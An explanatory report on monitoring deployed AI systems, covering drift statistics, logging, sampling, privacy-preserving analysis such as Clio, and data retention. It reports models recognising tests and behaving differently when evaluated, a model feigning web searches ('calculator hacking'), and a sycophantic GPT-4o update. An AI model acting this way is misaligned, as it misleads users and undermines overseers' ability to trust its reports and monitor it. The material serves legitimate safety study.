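# Monitoring AI systems after deployment for safety, legal compliance and usefulness

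## What deployment monitoring is and why it is needed

Deployment monitoring is the continuing measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in real use, from launch until retirement. Its purpose is to find out whether the system still works, complies with the law, and is worth running, and whether it causes unacceptable harm. For instance, a hospital that uses software to flag suspicious X-rays might check each month how many flagged patients turned out to be ill, how many ill patients the software missed, and whether radiologists still look at the flags.

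Monitoring covers more than the model, the trained mathematical core that turns inputs into outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring to include any tracking, evaluation or data collection on a system and the components that interact directly with it. Under this definition, the monitoring period begins once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a trial on a single hospital ward counts. The report excludes wider questions, such as how quickly businesses adopt AI.

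### Providers, deployers and operators

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines the two parties that do most of this monitoring. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Hospitals, banks and employers are typical deployers, but a person using a chatbot privately is not one. A bank that builds its own credit model and applies it to its own customers is both provider and deployer.

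In ordinary usage, "operator" means whoever runs a system in service and answers for its use, usually the deployer. The EU AI Act uses the word more broadly, for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors, and the authorised representatives whom providers appoint inside the EU. A legal text about "operators" may therefore bind a company that has never run the system. The Act calls the provider's share of monitoring "post-market monitoring" and attaches legal duties to it. The term covers everything providers do to collect and review experience from use so that they can see when a system needs correction.

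No single party has a complete view of a deployed AI system. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and stability, and adopting organisations to check that the tool is safe in their clinical routine. It warns that data kept within each organisation may hinder this work. Dividing the work is harder still for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) find that developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility for agents, and that none of them can make an agent reliable alone.

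### What tests before release leave open

Developers test their systems before release, often at length, but these tests cannot settle how a system will behave afterwards, so monitoring is still needed. One reason is that test settings are artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measured how well a model could tell tests from real use. They gave the language model GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. For every kind of conventional test, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

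A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. GPT-5.2 can spot a test when asked, but it raises the possibility less often unprompted. In tests designed to catch scheming and cheating, it reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples. Even the lowest of these rates is more than sixty times the 0.018 per cent found in real traffic.

Test scores can also miss what matters to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in real use, and cites a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026)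 examines 28 documented deployments in education, health care and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. Because the cases were chosen to study the gap, they show that it occurs in several fields but provide little evidence of how common it is.

Testing can also miss problems by chance. Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. A language model, for example, typically picks each next word with some randomness. A single test therefore shows only one of the possible outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks the question ten times has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a service that receives the question a thousand times a day will give the dangerous answer about once a day.

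Better tests narrow these gaps. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in use. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts correlated closely with the later rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time.

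But for GPT-5.4, the model Williams and colleagues forecast before looking at the results, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the live one. Rare failures are a harder problem, and they note that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The method also depends on monitoring, because it needs recorded use of the last model to make its forecasts and recorded use of the new one to check them.

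### What changes after release

Even a perfect test would describe the system and its surroundings only as they were when the test was run. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people later change how they use a system, partly in response to its outputs, and find uses that nobody planned. In 2025, OpenAI observed that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

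Statisticians sort changes in the data into three kinds, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe for medical systems in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Here, *x* is the input a system receives and *y* is the right answer.

- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input does not. In symbols, *p(x)* changes while *p(y | x)* stays the same. A bank trains a loan model mostly on salaried staff and then starts to receive applications from freelancers. An applicant with a given income and history is as likely to repay as before, but the model now sees many people of a sort it has little experience of.
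- **Label shift**: the mix of outcomes changes, but cases with the same outcome look as they always did. Here *p(y)* changes while *p(x | y)* stays the same. In the flu season more of a clinic's patients have flu, though flu itself produces the same symptoms as in summer.
- **Concept drift**: the same input now has a different right answer, so *p(y | x)* changes while *p(x)* stays the same. A three-bedroom house that was worth 300,000 euros five years ago may sell for 400,000 today without a brick having moved.

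Label shift can cause larger errors than one might expect. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with flu have a high fever, as do 10 per cent of other patients. When 5 per cent of all patients have flu, a patient with a high fever has a 24 per cent chance of having it. If the share with flu rises to 30 per cent in January, that chance rises to 72 per cent. A model that learned the 24 per cent figure will then badly understate the risk, although neither the disease nor the software has changed.

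The distinction matters for monitoring because the three kinds are detected in different ways. Covariate shift changes the inputs, which the operator has immediately and can check with statistical tests. Pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so detecting it requires the true outcomes, which may arrive months later or never. In practice, the kinds often occur together.

A fourth source of change is the supplier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process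 and released the update. After two days of monitoring real use, the company recognised the fault, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version.

Users can notice a decline even when the model has not changed. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained of worse results. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, relays Anthropic's explanation that the models were sound but the software around them had three faults. One was in a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. The software instead kept clearing it at every turn, which made the tool seem forgetful. Anthropic's own checks missed all three faults because, according to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, the clearing fault appeared only in sessions that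 had been idle, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality.

Real use does not always give a clear signal either. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, when infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, the first complaints looked much like ordinary user feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. OpenAI had needed only a weekend, probably in large part because its fault began on a known date, while Anthropic's came and went.

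### Where the practice comes from

Other fields developed the main ideas of monitoring long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, an engineer at the American telephone manufacturer Western Electric, drew the first control chart, which plots a factory measurement over time with limits that separate ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. Researchers now use later versions of the chart to track the inputs to medical AI.

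Doctors and regulators learned from thalidomide that drugs need monitoring after approval. The sedative went on sale in the late 1950s and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before manufacturers began to withdraw it in 1961. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects, in 1964, and the World Health Organization began to pool national reports in 1968.

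Deployment monitoring took its automation from software operations. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 the software industry was settling on "DevOps", which joins development to day-to-day operations and runs automatic checks throughout. "MLOps" later extended this to machine learning, but Rao and colleagues add that such tools supply only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. For example, an ordinary server monitor can measure how quickly a chatbot replies but cannot check whether the reply is true.

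### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

In a March 2026 NIST report (AI 800-4), Rao and colleagues try to organize the field by dividing monitoring into six categories.

| Category | Main question | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | True outcomes to score it against are late, costly or missing |
| Operations | Does the service run consistently? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
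| Human factors | Is the system clear to the people using it, and its output good? | Pop-up surveys mostly draw replies from unhappy users |
| Security | Can attackers or ill-intentioned users exploit it? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Rules vary between countries and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does its wide use benefit people? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

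Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a first list of the categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and presented it to participants in the largest of three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks, along with excerpts from a set of papers that had grown to 87, into the revised categories. (Rao and colleagues give total attendance as over 250, but their figures for the three sessions add up to 216.) Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller one. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may have neglected human factors.

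The main finding is that everyone agrees monitoring is needed, but validated methods, best practices and shared terms remain immature. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said, and another asked how monitoring differs from an audit. These findings draw on notes and on papers dated no later than June 2025. They show what practitioners find difficult, but nobody tested which methods work.

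Other sources support this conclusion, however. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, even though the field has decades of experience monitoring drugs. The terminology is also unsettled, so two teams could both report that labels had drifted and mean different things. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, uses "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, whereas Dolin and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the true outcomes.

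### The monitoring loop

Monitoring runs in a loop. The operator first records what the system received, did and returned. This should be planned early, because *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information nobody collected from the start may be impossible to recover. Someone then compares the records with a baseline, which is performance or data measured when the system was working properly, and judges whether any difference is noise, a harmless change in the people the system serves or the start of real harm. If the difference matters, the operator or the provider acts, perhaps by repairing the system, returning it to an earlier version or switching it off. They also report the problem to those who need to know, who may include users, the other party and a public authority. Last, they update the evidence on which their confidence in the system rests, namely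 the tests, the baseline and the claims they make for it. OpenAI did some of this after April 2025, when it began adding tests for sycophancy to the checks that a new model must go through before release.

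## What gets recorded, and the limits that privacy sets

Monitoring data includes the system's inputs and outputs, the versions of the model and its surrounding software, response times and errors. People supply much of the rest, including staff decisions to override the system, complaints, ratings and, eventually, outcomes for people such as patients or borrowers.

Many organisations collect only technical data, such as response times, accuracy and drift. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) takes this finding from a review by Naveed and colleagues and proposes a wider scheme, developed with Swedish organisations including Volvo, the tax agency and a university hospital. It advises teams to monitor the data, the model, the service that delivers the model's answers and the application together, and to choose measures of the system's value before building it. Technical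 data alone would not reveal, for example, that loan officers were ignoring a fast and accurate loan model.

### A log entry for one loan decision

A bank might keep the following record of a single (invented) decision.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Case code | L-48213 | Which complaint or repayment record belongs to this decision? |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 10:42 | Did a problem begin before or after a known change? |
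| Versions | Credit model 3.2; refuse above 8% risk | Which other decisions share the same fault? |
| Inputs | Freelancer; €2,900 a month; wants €12,000 | Are the applicants changing? Were the data correct? |
| Output | 11% risk of default; refuse | Do predicted risks match real ones? |
| Service | 0.4 seconds; credit history found on second try | Did the system decide with data missing? |
| Human decision | Officer approved: new two-year contract | How often do staff overrule the system, and are they right? |
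| Complaint | None | Do some groups of applicants object more than others? |
| Outcome | Added March 2028: repaid in full | Was the prediction any good? |

The bank fills in the last two rows later, which it can do only if its complaints and repayment systems use the same case code.

The version field should cover more than the model. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were in the surrounding software, so a log with only the model's name would not have helped explain them. For a language model, the operator also needs the version of the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) and any documents the software retrieved for it. For an agent, the log should hold each tool call and its result, because the agent's own account is not enough. In the "calculator hacking" that Williams and colleagues measured, the model acted as if it had run a web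 search, and a reviewer needs the tool record to see that it had not.

### Which cases to examine

A service with a million conversations a month cannot have people read them all, so the operator has to use a sample. What the operator can learn depends on how it chooses the sample.

Reviewers can estimate how often a problem occurs by reading a random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection. Suppose they read 1,000 of the million conversations and find serious errors in 20, an estimated error rate of 2 per cent. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.44 percentage points, where *p* is the estimated rate and *n* is the number of conversations read. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the estimate, between about 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. A sample of 1,000 would be nearly as precise if the service handled ten million conversations. But random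 samples, like tests before release, will usually miss very rare failures.

Operators look for failures in flagged cases, which a user, a rule or an automated filter has marked as suspicious. Reading these cases is an efficient way to collect examples, but it does not give the error rate. If a filter flags 5,000 of a million conversations and 4,000 of these contain serious errors, the error rate is 80 per cent among the flagged conversations only. Dividing 4,000 by a million gives 0.4 per cent, which leaves out the errors the filter missed. If it missed 16,000, the true rate is 2 per cent, five times higher. The number of errors found also changes whenever somebody adjusts the filter, even if the system behaves as before.

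An operator can get both examples and a rate by sampling each group at random and weighting the results by group size. Suppose reviewers find 400 errors in 500 flagged conversations and 8 in 500 unflagged ones. The estimated total is 0.8 × 5,000 + 0.016 × 995,000, or 19,920 errors, which is again about 2 per cent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the eight errors in the unflagged sample, so the operator would benefit from reading more unflagged conversations.

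Monitoring results also depend on how conversations are sampled. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods that Anthropic's researchers have used to sample conversations with Claude. One picks conversations at random, so short and long ones count equally. The other picks the model's replies at random and then keeps one per conversation, which favours long conversations. If a service has 900 conversations with one reply each and 100 with twenty, the long ones make up 10 per cent of conversations but 69 per cent of replies. A team that switches methods between two reports could mistake the difference for a change in how people use the product.

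Users choose whether to give feedback, and dissatisfied users have more reason to do so. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are unhappy, and 20 per cent of them answer a survey, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The operator receives 20 bad ratings and 18 good ones, so more than half its feedback is negative although 90 per cent of its users are content. Complaints can also understate a problem. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, people may not report harm if reporting is burdensome or if they do not know they can. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may not know that software played a part. A sudden jump in complaints still deserves attention, because people's willingness to complain probably changes more slowly than a faulty system does.

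### Who sees what

The provider and the deployer can each log only what they can observe. The provider knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the last update, while the deployer knows what staff use the system for, whether they follow its advice and how the cases turn out. A company that sells hospitals an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may receive every score its software produces but never learn which patients developed sepsis.

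Many deployers use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of the provider or a cloud company. The deployer can log the text it sends and receives, along with the time and the version name that the provider reports. It usually cannot see the training data, the model's internal workings, the provider's safety filters, failures in other customers' systems or faults in the servers. For example, when infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, customers' logs would probably have contained worse answers under an unchanged model name.

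Even skilled investigators can fail without enough access. In an exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Outsiders generally lack that access too. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a company's internal teams typically have full access and trusted outside auditors have partial access, while independent researchers and users can only try inputs and observe outputs. Regulators' access falls somewhere between that of the auditors and the internal teams. Users do have the advantage of encountering failures that never arise in controlled tests.

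Each company that helps run an AI system also keeps its own log. One answer from a shop's chatbot may involve the shop's website, a second company's search tool, a third's cloud platform and a fourth's model. Unless all four attach the same case code to their records, nobody can easily reconstruct what happened. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data which companies cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Employers' logs also omit some use, because employees put work questions to chatbots through their personal accounts.

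### The conflict with privacy

The most useful records are often the ones users would least like a company to keep. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and their employers' plans. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate 5,000 conversations with Claude for privacy, and about 10 per cent contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. Deleting names does not fully protect users' identities, because the times and details of their activity may still identify them.

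One way to protect privacy is data minimisation, which means recording only what a stated purpose requires. The bank in the example above uses a case code instead of a name, and it could also store an income band instead of the exact income. But each field the bank drops leaves it unable to answer some later question. If it doesn't record applicants' age or sex, for example, it will struggle to check whether the model treats some groups worse than others.

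Companies can also let only a few authorised staff open raw records, and they can delete records quickly. Quick deletion reduces the damage from a leak, but many outcomes are only known much later. A bank that deletes everything after 30 days cannot compare its predictions with defaults two years later. It could instead delete the free text early and keep the score, the version and the case code until the loan ends. The EU AI Act also sets a minimum period for keeping some logs. Another option is aggregate analysis, which looks for patterns across many conversations without anyone reading them.

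### Clio, step by step

Clio, which Anthropic described publicly in December 2024, is the best-documented system for analyzing chatbot use in aggregate. Researchers use it to study how people use Claude.

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations. A language model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It assigns each to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats. For a large sample, *k* can run into the thousands.
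3. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A language model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow tasks, which analysts explore as a map or a tree.

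In tests by Tamkin and colleagues, an automated rater found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The rater was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples. The method costs an estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations.

To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94 per cent of them in the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, the material that matters most for safety, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test data, because the model that wrote the conversations tended to avoid producing harmful ones.

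Clio can find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Clio grouped their requests. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinating to produce spam, and banned them. For such investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The privacy results above therefore apply to Clio's use in research, not in enforcement.

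Tamkin and colleagues also list limits that better models would not remove. Clio finds only recurring patterns, so it will miss a single case of extreme misuse. It cannot establish what a user intended or what they did after the conversation ended. It also cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### What outside researchers and attackers found in 2026

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let three outside teams design their own studies with the tool. The teams were from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May but received only descriptions of groups of conversations, along with counts. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people were handing Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research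 had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

These privacy rules made errors hard to catch. Claude's answers depend on how a researcher words the question, and nobody could read the conversations to check the answers. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

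Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several biases in the method. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, and may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories, rather than the open-ended groups, to measure how common a harm is. It adds that the 2024 accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations, so they cannot support claims about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Random sampling cannot correct these biases, because they arise when Claude reads the conversation.

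Whether the method protects privacy is disputed. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to examine the groups it planned to publish, and the team could not identify any user. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked artificial medical chats in a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations to the data. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases, and were almost never wrong when they claimed a match. The attack reached fewer chats when the dataset was large.

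Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it reveals the sampling dates only after a study and planted conversations would have to survive random selection from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues answer that if the tool is opened to outside researchers, some people will know a study's design in advance and may have a motive to exploit it. The Imperial test covered only an attacker who reads what Anthropic publishes, so it does not settle the disagreement, and nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system. Annamalai and colleagues prefer systems such as URANIA, which have formal guarantees that mathematically limit how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees but judged them difficult to apply to Clio's detailed written descriptions.

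### Contracts that forbid retention

Aggregate analysis still requires the provider to hold conversations for a time, and some customers will not allow that. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines "zero data retention" to mean that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, and that its staff cannot review them.

Automatic checks can still examine each request as it passes. But OpenAI's existing checks for these customers look at each interaction alone, and the company acknowledges that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions. A person who splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests might pass every check. The spam accounts that Clio found would probably have passed too.

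Without stored conversations, the provider also cannot apply a new test to last month's use, investigate a complaint from its own records, or run simulations like those by Williams and colleagues, which replay past conversations. The missing conversations are probably not a random sample, because hospitals, banks and law firms have the strongest reasons to demand zero retention. The provider's data therefore overrepresents consumers and underrepresents some of the settings where errors do the most harm. Tamkin and colleagues left zero-retention customers out of their analysis, and the 2026 studies used no data from business customers. The deployer can keep its own logs, but then only the deployer can learn from them.

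In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI at first resolved this conflict in opposite ways. From June, Anthropic required at least 30 days' data retention for its Claude Fable 5 model, even when customers used it through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* tells customers with zero-retention agreements to turn on retention for the part of their account that uses such models, unless they have express permission not to. In August OpenAI kept zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. When the system raises an alert, OpenAI learns the type of activity but not the content, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

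Two weeks later Anthropic agreed to relax its retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses had complained that they could not use the best models with sensitive information. Anthropic now plans to let such customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, in phases from autumn 2026. The standard policy for everyone else remains 30-day retention.

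Neither company gave much technical detail when it announced its system, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much misuse either would catch. OpenAI's design leaves part of the investigation to the customer. If an alert suggests a cyberattack, OpenAI must decide whether to act before anyone there can read the conversation, and only the customer can check whether the alert was false. That may work well when a rogue employee is to blame, but a customer that is misusing the model has little reason to admit it.

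## Detecting that a system has changed or got worse

Once an operator has records and a baseline, it can check whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. Teams often confuse the two. True outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running, so changes in the inputs and predictions serve as a stand-in for performance, as Naveed and colleagues note. Relying on these changes can lead to false alarms or missed drops in performance.

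### Two questions, two tests

Dolin and colleagues propose a separate hypothesis test for each question. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, usually that nothing is wrong, and rejects it only if the observed data would be unlikely if H₀ were true. Let *p₀* and *p₁* be the distributions of the data at the baseline and now, and let *M₀* and *M₁* be the system's performance, such as its accuracy, at those times. Let *τ* be the largest fall in performance that the operator will tolerate.

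- **Data test**: H₀ is *p₀* = *p₁*, and the alternative is *p₀* ≠ *p₁*.
- **Performance test**: H₀ is *M₀* − *M₁* ≤ *τ*, and the alternative is *M₀* − *M₁* > *τ*.

If a contract or regulator sets a minimum level of performance, the operator can instead test whether *M₁* has dropped below that level. The value of *τ* cannot be determined by statistics. In a hospital, *τ* should be the smallest drop in performance that would matter to patients.

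A system's input data can change a great deal while its performance stays within the tolerated range. Suppose a bank's loan model is right about 92 per cent of salaried applicants and 82 per cent of freelancers. When freelancers make up 20 per cent of applicants, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. If their share doubles to 40 per cent, accuracy falls to 88 per cent. With a few hundred applicants, a statistical test for changes in the data will almost certainly detect the shift, but a bank that tolerates a fall of three percentage points has no reason to replace the model.

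In pure concept drift, accuracy falls but a test of the inputs detects no change. Dolin and colleagues suggest running the performance test when the data test raises an alarm. This is safe only if the data test covers the true outcomes as well as the inputs. An operator that tests only the inputs, and waits for an alarm before checking accuracy, might never discover that accuracy has fallen.

### Measuring change in the data

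Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI), which the credit-scoring author Edward Lewis named in 1994. The analyst sorts cases into bins, such as income bands, and compares the share of cases in each bin at the baseline, *qⱼ*, with the share now, *pⱼ*:

PSI = Σ (*pⱼ* − *qⱼ*) × ln(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. For the bank above, the salaried share fell from 0.8 to 0.6, which contributes −0.2 × ln(0.75), or 0.058. The freelance share rose from 0.2 to 0.4, which contributes 0.2 × ln(2), or 0.139. The index is their sum, 0.197.

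Lewis suggested that an index value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. These limits are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2. A larger problem is that the limits don't account for sample size. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) simulated a million samples from an unchanged population and sorted them into 10 equal bins. The index reached 0.25 in 23.6 per cent of samples with 50 cases, but almost never in samples with 200.

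Random variation alone pushes the index above zero. With *B* bins and *n* cases, its average value when nothing has changed is roughly (*B* − 1)/*n*. For 10 bins, that is 0.18 with 50 cases, most of the way to the alarm threshold of 0.25, but only 0.018 with 500 cases. Potgieter and colleagues also fault the index for missing real shifts in large samples, because with 500 cases and a true value of 0.1, it hardly ever reached 0.25. This criticism is weaker, because a true value of 0.1 calls for investigation at most on Lewis's scale.

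The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins and adjusts for sample size. For any income, the analyst works out what share of applicants earned that much or less, at the baseline and now. The test statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between the two shares at any income. At the 5 per cent level, the test raises an alarm if *D* exceeds

1.36 × √((*n₀* + *n₁*) / (*n₀* × *n₁*))

where *n₀* and *n₁* are the two sample sizes. With 1,000 applicants in each sample the limit is 0.061. If 40 per cent of applicants used to earn less than €2,500 a month and 48 per cent do now, the gap is at least 0.08 and the test raises an alarm. With 100 applicants in each sample the limit rises to 0.19, and the same gap passes.

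But with 100,000 in each, the limit is 0.006, and the test will flag a shift of less than one percentage point, which is too small to matter to the bank. Potgieter and colleagues therefore build the tolerance into the data test as well. Their null hypothesis is that no category's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, *δ*, such as five percentage points. If no share moves by more than *δ*, the average default rate can change by at most *δ* times the sum of the categories' default rates, so a bank can translate *δ* into money. For three risk bands with default rates of 1, 3 and 8 per cent, a *δ* of 0.05 limits the change to 0.6 percentage points.

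Both the index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test look at one variable at a time, so they can miss a change in how variables go together. Applicants' ages and incomes might each have the same distribution as before although the young applicants are now the rich ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. It uses a kernel, *k*, a formula that scores how similar two cases are, from 1 for identical cases down towards 0 for very different ones:

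MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

If old and new cases come from the same population, an old case resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the statistic is close to zero. The analyst can run a permutation test to decide how far from zero is too far. A computer pools the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled results are at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

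None of these measures shows why the data changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that rates customers as riskier if they have several recent credit enquiries. If a new lender enters the market and runs credit checks on everybody for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody has become less likely to repay. The bank therefore has to investigate the cause of the alarm before acting on it.

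### Has accuracy fallen from 90 to 85 per cent?

The performance test needs cases with known outcomes, called labelled cases, which are usually scarce. Suppose a hospital's X-ray model was right in 90 per cent of cases when it was introduced, and the hospital fears that accuracy has dropped to 85 per cent. To check, radiologists must label a random sample of cases large enough to detect a drop of that size.

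The answer depends on two error rates. The hospital accepts a 5 per cent chance of an alarm if accuracy is still 90 per cent. It also wants an 80 per cent chance of an alarm, known as the power of the test, if accuracy really is 85 per cent. The test is one-sided, because only a fall matters. With *a₀* = 0.90 and *a₁* = 0.85, the usual approximation is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*a₀*(1 − *a₀*)) + 0.842 × √(*a₁*(1 − *a₁*))) / (*a₀* − *a₁*)]²

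The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5 per cent and 80 per cent. The result is [(0.494 + 0.301) / 0.05]², or about 250 cases.

In practice, the hospital would raise an alarm if it found 33 or more errors among 250 cases. A healthy system makes 25 on average and one that has slipped to 85 per cent makes 37 or 38. (Because errors come in whole numbers, the real false-alarm rate of this rule is nearer 6 per cent.)

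With only 50 labelled cases, a test at the same level would miss the drop about two times in three, so failing to detect a drop would be weak evidence that there was none. The figure of 250 assumes that the original 90 per cent is known exactly. If it also came from a sample, the hospital needs about 540 cases from each period. The calculation also sets the tolerance *τ* at zero. If the hospital tolerates a fall of two points, it must distinguish 85 per cent from 88 per cent, which takes about 775 cases.

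### Adding up the evidence case by case

If the hospital tests the X-ray model in batches of 250 cases and the model breaks completely just after a batch begins, the hospital finds out only when the batch is full. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead updates after every case. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and hospitals now use it to monitor surgery.

The chart keeps a running total, *S*, which starts at zero. After each case it adds a weight, *W*, and if the total would drop below zero, it goes back to zero:

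*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *Wₜ*)

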